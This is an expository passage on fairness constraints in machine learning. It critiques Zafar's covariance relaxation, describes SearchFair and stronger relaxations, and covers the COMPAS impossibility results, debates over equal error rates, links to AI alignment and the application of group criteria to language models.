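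The relaxation can also exclude a classifier that satisfies demographic parity exactly. If the distances are 1, 1, −1, −1 in one group and 5, 5, −1, −1 in the other, the classifier accepts half of each group, but the average distances are 0 and 2. With two groups of equal size, the covariance is a quarter of the difference, or 0.5, so a strict constraint would rule out this classifier.

Course notes from spring 2025 at the University of Illinois Chicago defend the extra weight given to people far from the decision boundary by arguing that the model is more certain about them. That may be a reason to care about distance, but a person the classifier accepts narrowly gets the same loan as one it accepts by a wide margin.

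In 2019, Zafar and colleagues wrote that if acceptance rates are equal, the covariance will be approximately zero in a large enough training set. They added in a footnote that "the converse is not true", which is why they call the covariance "a proxy". The first example shows that the footnote is right, but the second contradicts the main claim. A larger training set would not help, because a thousand copies of the same eight people would still have a covariance of 0.5. The claim would hold if the two groups had the same distribution of signed distances, which is a much stronger condition than equal acceptance rates.

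Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, identified a related weakness. Many classifiers add a constant, called the intercept, to everyone's score. Changing it moves the decision boundary without changing its direction, and it can change both groups' acceptance rates. The covariance stays the same, because adding a constant to every distance raises both averages equally. In the first example, the effect is as follows:

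| Added to every distance | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The same covariance can occur with a large advantage for A, a smaller advantage for B, or parity. Training chooses the intercept to reduce the loss, so the constraint does not directly control which outcome occurs.

### The corrected error-rate constraint

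The error-rate constraint also averaged errors over whole groups, a fault that Zafar's team corrected in 2019. For false positives, a whole-group average equals the average among people with negative labels multiplied by their share of the group. In the COMPAS data, people with negative labels are those who did not reoffend, and they make up 48% of black people and 61% of white people. So if the whole-group averages are equal, the average among black non-reoffenders must be 0.61/0.48, or about 1.27, times the average among white non-reoffenders.

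The corrected constraint for false positives is

|(1/N⁻) Σ (z − z̄⁻) g(y, x)| ≤ c

Here N⁻ is the number of people with negative labels, z̄⁻ is the average of z among them, and the sum includes only these people.

Even with the correction, g still measures how far a mistaken decision lies from the boundary. Suppose each group has ten people with negative labels. The classifier wrongly labels four members of one group positive, each at a distance of 1, and one member of the other group, at a distance of 4. The distances sum to 4 in each group, so the covariance is zero, but the false positive rates are 40% and 10%. Lohaus and colleagues compared the two relaxations for acceptance rates and found that the version with the minimum function follows the real gap more closely than plain signed distance does, though they still considered it far from accurate.

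### Bounds on the real gap

In *Fairness-aware Classification*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019) had constructed similar counterexamples with small datasets. In one, a measure based on average signed distance was 0 while the real gap in acceptance rates was 0.25. In the other, the real gap was 0 and the measure was 0.5. They responded by keeping an easier substitute for the real gap and calculating how far the two could differ.

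They began by rewriting the gap between groups 1 and 0 as

P(d(x) > 0 | z = 1) + P(d(x) < 0 | z = 0) − 1.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the sudden jump at the boundary with a convex curve in the constraint that keeps the gap from becoming too large, and with a concave curve in the constraint that keeps it from becoming too negative. Both constraints are then convex. For the convex curve, they proved that

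ψ(gap − smallest possible gap) ≤ substitute − smallest possible substitute,

where ψ is a function that depends on the chosen curve and the sizes of the groups. A matching inequality covers the other direction. A designer can start with the largest acceptable gap and work backward to the limits that training must impose.

The same paper has a simple test for whether a constraint is necessary. Among classifiers that do not use the sensitive attribute, the one with the largest gap accepts exactly the people whose features make them at least as likely as average to belong to group 1. Reversing every decision gives the largest gap in the other direction. If both gaps are small enough, every classifier trained on those features is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues gave the example of an admissions process based only on grades, where 51% of the men and 48% of the women have high grades, so no rule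 can produce a gap above three percentage points.

The bounds themselves were less useful. Lohaus and colleagues used a common pair of curves and an artificial dataset to examine the version that the same three researchers published elsewhere in 2019. No classifier satisfied both constraints, even when the permitted gap was set at 1.13 in both directions. Since a real gap can never exceed 1, no classifier could meet a meaningful limit. Lohaus and colleagues concluded that such guarantees often either apply to no classifier or are too loose to matter.

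### Searching for a fair classifier

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, does not need the relaxation to be accurate. It minimizes

L(f) + λR(f) + βΩ(f),

where L is the loss, R is a convex relaxation of the gap, and Ω is a penalty on complicated classifiers. The term R has a sign, so it can favor either group. With a small λ the trained classifier usually favors one group, and with a large λ it favors the other. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild technical conditions, the real gap changes continuously as λ changes. It must therefore pass through zero somewhere between the two settings. SearchFair looks for that point by repeatedly halving the interval and measuring the actual gap each time. The guarantee covers fairness up to sampling error, but it does not cover accuracy.

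The researchers tested SearchFair on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. They compared it with Zafar's constraint, a similar linear constraint by Donini and colleagues, a method by Cotter and colleagues for the non-convex problem, an unconstrained classifier, and a constant classifier that gives everyone the same decision. They ran most of the methods both with a linear boundary and with an RBF kernel, which lets the boundary curve around small clusters of people.

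SearchFair's fairness gaps were always close to zero, and among the trained classifiers only Cotter's method matched it. Zafar's constraint gave reasonable results on census data and a Dutch dataset when the boundary was linear, but usually did worse when it was flexible. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the constraint brought little or no improvement with either boundary. On the census data, however, all the methods that achieved demographic parity did so by coming close to the constant classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone.

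According to Lohaus and colleagues, flexible boundaries cause trouble because a classifier can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing the signed distances of a few people, which shifts a group's average without changing many decisions. In a test on 1,000 people from the census data, the penalty on complexity mostly determined how fair the classifier was, and tightening the fairness constraint had no effect on the real gap when that penalty was weak.

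### Can tuning rescue the constraint?

Zafar's team had evidence that the covariance works better in practice than these examples suggest. On the census and bank data, the gap in acceptance rates shrank along with the covariance as they tightened the constraint, and a gap of zero corresponded to a covariance of roughly zero. The relationship was nearly the same for people outside the training data. They reported that linear and RBF boundaries performed very similarly on both datasets. The covariance also followed the gap in error rates on the New York police data and, less closely, on the COMPAS data.

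A designer can also train classifiers with several values of c, measure each one's acceptance rates on held-out data, and choose the best, rather than trust the covariance. Friedler and colleagues found that varying the parameter on the *Ricci* data produced a clear trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

This is a good defence when one of the available settings gives an acceptable result, but sometimes none does. In an artificial test by Zafar's team, an RBF classifier with c = 0 still accepted 45% of one group and 37% of the other, with an accuracy of only 0.56. Zero is the smallest possible value of c, so tuning it could not have tightened the constraint further. Lipton and colleagues found a similar limit on their admissions data.

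Lohaus and colleagues set the fairness parameter to zero and chose the remaining settings for accuracy alone, which may have put Zafar's method at a disadvantage. They acknowledged that choosing those settings with fairness in mind tends to improve the older methods, although SearchFair remained competitive. But they objected that one then can't tell whether the constraint or the choice of settings made the classifier fair. This matters more to researchers comparing constraints than to a bank that has checked the gap on new applicants.

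SearchFair's proof also suggests a modest repair to Zafar's constraint, which limits the absolute value of the covariance and so forces the search to stop at zero. SearchFair accepts any convex relaxation that meets its conditions, and signed covariance is convex. Letting the covariance change sign could remove the remaining gap, provided that the search reaches some classifiers that favor one group and some that favor the other.

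### Stronger relaxations

Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, returned to the exact problem. They gave each person a variable that is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, which let them count acceptances directly. However, a solver may have to search a huge number of combinations of zeros and ones.

Solvers usually begin by letting the variables that record each person's acceptance take fractional values. In the most obvious formulation, this removes the fairness requirement, because the solver can keep the unconstrained classifier and set every variable to one half, which counts as accepting half of each group. Deza and colleagues showed that Zafar's constraint can be derived from this weak formulation by dropping the limits of 0 and 1 on the variables and rearranging the inequalities. A constant that must be large for the relaxation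 to be valid then becomes a tuning setting. Their stronger relaxation considers each person's loss and acceptance together, which makes the fairness requirement harder to evade.

The tests of the formulations used small artificial regression problems with 15 to 100 people and a one-hour time limit. The gap in the table is the relative difference between the best solution found and the solver's lower bound on the best possible one, and a smaller gap means a tighter formulation.

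| Average over all settings | Obvious formulation | Stronger formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 76.9% | 16.9% |
| Gap at the end | 36.6% | 4.9% |

Exact solutions remained very hard to compute for more than 100 people. For larger datasets, Deza and colleagues recommend either solving the stronger relaxation alone, which took about a quarter of a second on average in these tests, or using it as the starting point for a step-by-step search that measures the real gap.

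They also compared the relaxations on data generated by Zafar's procedure. As they varied one weight of a logistic regression, the stronger relaxation followed the true objective more closely than Zafar's did. The best solution under Zafar's relaxation had a weight close to zero, where the classifier is fair only because it doesn't use the features.

But a closer approximation did not necessarily work better on new people. Deza and colleagues found that constraints close to the exact one tend to leave many people almost on the boundary, where a tiny change in their features reverses the decision. A classifier can then pass a fairness test in training and fail it on new data. Zafar's relaxation partly avoids this because it responds to how far people are from the boundary, not just which side they are on, although this also makes it a less accurate approximation. Deza and colleagues got a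 similar benefit by requiring parity at several score thresholds around zero instead of only at zero. With that change, their relaxation outperformed Zafar's on new cases in their experiments with real data.

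## Conflicting criteria and the debate over alignment, 2016 to 2026

A better relaxation brings a classifier closer to the criterion its designer chose, but it does not determine which criterion to choose. A 2016 dispute over COMPAS was about that choice. ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in ProPublica's data and showed that when base rates differ, equally reliable labels result in unequal error rates.

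### Why the criteria conflict

Write b for a group's base rate and PPV for the share of positive predictions that are right. PPV is one minus the false discovery rate, so equal PPVs are one of Zafar's five forms of avoiding disparate mistreatment. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of n people, the classifier correctly labels n·b·(1 − FNR) people positive. For each of them it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the n(1 − b) people whose true label is negative gives Chouldechova's identity:

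FPR = [b/(1 − b)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In Zafar's version of the COMPAS data, the base rates are 52% for black people and 39% for white people. Suppose each group has 2,000 people, and a classifier has a PPV of 0.65 and an FNR of 0.35 in both.

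| | Base rate 52% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,040 | 780 |
| Of these, labeled high risk | 676 | 507 |
| People who do not reoffend | 960 | 1,220 |
| Of these, labeled high risk | 364 | 273 |
| False positive rate | 38% | 22% |

A designer could equalize the false positive rates instead, but then the labels would no longer be equally reliable. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, 70% of the high-risk labels would be right in the first group and 58% in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same label differently for black and white defendants.

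Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates could affect sentences. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average difference in sentence length between non-reoffenders in the two groups is that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With the rates in the table and a label that adds 12 months, black non-reoffenders would serve nearly two months more on average than white ones.

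Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions on scores that express probabilities. Calibration requires that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. The two balance conditions require that the average score be the same in both groups among people with positive labels, and also among people with negative labels. All three conditions can hold together only if the features predict every label perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

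The proof is short. Let s₊ and s₋ be the average scores of people with positive and negative labels, which balance makes the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

b = b·s₊ + (1 − b)·s₋

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

b₁ − b₂ = (b₁ − b₂)(s₊ − s₋)

If the base rates differ, s₊ − s₋ must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with a positive label must score 1 and everyone with a negative label must score 0. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score always satisfies the three conditions but doesn't distinguish between people.

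### Zafar's answer: bounded gaps

Zafar and colleagues discussed both results in their 2017 paper and accepted that a classifier cannot avoid all five forms of disparate mistreatment at once when base rates differ. They proposed looking for the best fairness a classifier can achieve, even if it is imperfect. In practice, this means letting each error rate differ between groups by at most a small amount ε.

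They applied this tolerance only to the three forms their method covers, but even those can conflict. A group's overall error rate is b·FNR + (1 − b)·FPR, where b is the group's base rate. If two groups share the same FNR and FPR but have different base rates, their overall error rates match only when FNR equals FPR.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result, in which the data must come close to perfect prediction or equal base rates as the permitted gaps shrink to zero. The proof does not establish whether a gap of, say, five percentage points is workable. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that are arithmetically possible for two groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many such combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

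The COMPAS base rates fall within that range. False positive rates of 22% and 17%, with false negative rates of 50% and 45%, give PPVs of about 71% and 67%. No gap exceeds five points, and overall accuracy is about 67%, the same as for Zafar's unconstrained classifier. However, the group with the higher base rate has both the higher false positive rate and the higher false negative rate.

Even when these rates are arithmetically possible, a classifier may also be unable to reach them from the available features. Bell and colleagues searched real datasets for selections of people that would satisfy all three constraints. Their search used the true labels, which a classifier doesn't have when it makes predictions, and still sometimes failed. On employment data where the base rates of racial groups ranged from 42% to 50%, a suitable selection existed at every size they tried. On a Ukrainian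 language exam with base rates of 4% for women and 11% for men, none existed at any size. Bounded gaps are therefore a reasonable aim for data like COMPAS, but a designer has to check whether they are attainable in each case.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, raised a difficulty that does not depend on base rates. In their framework, a criterion compares the average of some function of people's features between groups. They proved that if the groups' features differ at all, a classifier can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still violate another one. Adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest possible remaining violation but never guarantees that it is zero. A checklist therefore cannot certify that a classifier is fair. However, the theorem counts every difference between groups as a possible violation, including differences that nobody would object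 to, so a classifier that passes a sensible checklist may have no objectionable fault.

### The case against equal rates

The impossibility results apply when a designer wants to satisfy several criteria at once. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, objected to requiring either equal decision rates or equal error rates, even alone, because either requirement can harm people in every group.

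Their main example is screening for diabetes, based on survey data from about 18,000 US patients. They assumed that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%, and that for the others its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A model that estimates risk from age, body mass index and race puts 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients above that threshold. Equalizing the screening rates at 85% would mean screening White patients if their risk is above about 1%, but Asian patients only if their risk is above about 2.5%. Some White patients would be screened unnecessarily, and some Asian patients would miss screening that would help them.

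Equalizing error rates has a similar effect. With a single threshold of 1.5%, the false negative rate is 1.7% for White patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients bring both rates to 0.7%, but leave the same kinds of patients worse off. The original gap arises because error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so groups can have different rates even when every patient gets the best decision for their risk.

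Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also found that hiding race from the screening model harms patients. A model without race would deny useful screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients and recommend unnecessary screening for about 9% of White patients. This supports the 2018 critique of group-blind classifiers in a setting where errors affect patients' health.

The best reply, though not written as one, comes from Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), who asked in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* when people have a moral claim to equal error rates. One such case is when a model is less accurate on one group's data even though base rates are equal. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues agree that error rates are a useful test in cases like this. They cite speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers, where nothing suggests that one group's speech should be harder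 to transcribe.

The disagreement is about groups whose base rates differ because of past injustice. A single threshold treats a given mistake as equally costly for everyone. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold for accepting someone is

t = cost of a wrongful acceptance / (cost of a wrongful acceptance + cost of a wrongful refusal)

The value of t is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 0.25 when a wrongful refusal is three times as harmful as the other mistake. Weerts and colleagues argue that a refused loan may do more harm to someone whose group has long had trouble borrowing, and that this can justify a more lenient policy for that group.

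This is a good answer to anyone who regards a single threshold as neutral. But it justifies thresholds that reflect the harms involved, which would equalize error rates only by coincidence. It also doesn't justify equal error rates in the diabetes example, where raising the threshold for Asian patients withholds care from people who need it. In their own disease example, Weerts and colleagues likewise reject equal diagnosis rates when injustice has left one group sicker.

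Both papers also include a warning about labels that is relevant to Zafar's advice to use error rates when the labels are trustworthy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, which depends partly on whether the patient gets to see a doctor. They then compared the model's estimates with labels that also used blood tests. The model underestimated risk in all groups, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

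### Goodhart's law and alignment

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts and colleagues point out that anyone who trains a classifier under a fairness constraint has to assume that the fairness measure is an exception. Their main example is the threshold method of Hardt and colleagues, which sometimes equalizes error rates by making some decisions for the better-predicted group at random. In medicine, this harms some patients without helping any others. In hiring, it may help, because an interview that one applicant loses becomes available to another.

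Zafar's method relies on two proxies. It uses covariance as a proxy for the difference in error rates, and the difference in error rates as a proxy for fairness. A classifier can therefore satisfy the constraint and still produce a result few people would want. In one of the 2017 tests on synthetic data, constraining only false negatives narrowed the gap in false negative rates from 0.14 to 0.04 but widened the gap in false positive rates from 0.25 to 0.55.

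Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, deals with the same kind of failure. A system optimizes the objective its designers wrote down, which may leave out part of what they wanted. Researchers disagree about how closely this connects the two fields.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, treat fairness as one of the values an aligned system must respect. They describe biased algorithms in criminal justice and health care as "social value misalignment", because these systems do not do what society wants. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, similarly group violations of fairness, privacy and safety, and argue for assessing whole systems of people and software instead of single algorithms. A 2025 thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*,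 divides alignment into choosing the values and expressing them mathematically, and uses distributive justice as one of its two example values.

On this view, Zafar's criteria are early attempts at the mathematical half of the task, and the COMPAS dispute shows how hard the other half is. The analogy is limited because more autonomous systems, as Gabriel and Ghazavi note, also raise problems of control. An auditor can count a classifier's errors on past cases, but an autonomous agent may act in ways that nobody thought to test.

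Others see catastrophic risk and discrimination as rival concerns. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) draws on Gebru and Torres to argue that presenting misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers evade accountability. It also criticizes alignment research for concentrating on objectives and reward functions, a criticism that applies equally to fairness constraints. The accountability argument is about who benefits from describing risk this way. It could be right even if work on catastrophic risk takes no money or staff from work on discrimination, so it does not by itself show that the fields compete.

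A third group emphasizes shared methods. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) see a largely unused opportunity in combining technical definitions of fairness with alignment techniques such as training a model on human ratings of its answers. They warn that the model may learn the biases of the particular people who rate it. *Mitigating Social Bias in English and Urdu Language Models* (2025) uses a common alignment tool, the reward model, to score several candidate answers for bias and pick the best. This method is also subject to Goodhart's problem, since it can only be as good as the scores.

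The case for shared methods is easier to test than the other two positions because it implies that techniques from one field will work in the other. Anthis and colleagues cite encouraging results from Ganguli and colleagues, who improved models' performance on tests of bias and discrimination simply by instructing them to avoid harmful answers. But Anthis and colleagues caution that good performance on such tests does not amount to fairness.

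### Do the criteria apply to language models?

Zafar's criteria require a yes-or-no decision about each person and a record of each person's group. The error-rate criterion also requires a true label. A language model that drafts an email or explains a recipe provides none of these. When an employer uses the same model to accept or reject job applications, the decisions and group records are available again, and an auditor can compare the groups' acceptance rates.

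Anthis and colleagues argue that missing data is not the only obstacle to applying group criteria to general-purpose models. Group criteria hold for a particular population, and a classifier that has equal error rates in one county may not have them in another. A general-purpose model has no fixed population, and the relevant sensitive attributes change with the task. A lender may want to exclude gender, but a doctor may need it, so removing it from the model would damage legitimate uses. Leaving it out of the training data is also impractical, because ordinary text is full of clues about its author. When developers connect several models, the combined system may be unfair even if each model is fair.

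Anthis and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose language model can be fair across all its uses, even by a single nontrivial group criterion. This is not a theorem, unlike the results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the problems. They recommend testing models in specific settings, where the older criteria still make sense.

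Researchers have also adapted the idea of equal rates to choices that are not about people. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes 800 questions that test whether a model favors one of the four main schools of Sunni law, and it treats choosing each school 25% of the time as neutral. Among 26 models, Gemini 3 Flash came close to an even split, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali school 35.6% of the time. After a correction for the number of tests, only Claude Opus 4.5 differed significantly from an even split.

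The test resembles demographic parity, with schools of law in place of social groups. It works because the model has to select an answer, and would be harder to apply to a free-form essay on Islamic law. The 25% target is a value judgment, since one could also argue for shares that reflect how many Muslims follow each school.

### Zafar's work since 2024

Zafar became a professor in Bochum on April 1, 2024, after five and a half years in industry at Bosch and Amazon Web Services. In *Bilal Zafar Wants to Make AI Fairer*, a profile by HGI, the university's institute for IT security, he said that language models sometimes give racially or sexually charged answers and also have subtler biases. He and his team want to find ways to prevent these problems.

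The team's research is broader than fairness. According to its page at RC Trust, its research center, the team studies how language models' understanding of the world differs from people's, and how techniques that make models cheaper to run affect their performance. It also works on measuring how much people should trust AI. The team writes that "it is not always clear what it means" for a language model to be biased, and it draws on the social sciences to make the idea measurable. Zafar and colleagues defined disparate mistreatment by five error rates in 2017, but his team treats how to define bias in language models as an open research question.

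On his website, Zafar describes his interests as making models fairer, easier to explain and more robust. His website, his team's page and the HGI profile do not mention AI alignment or catastrophic risk.
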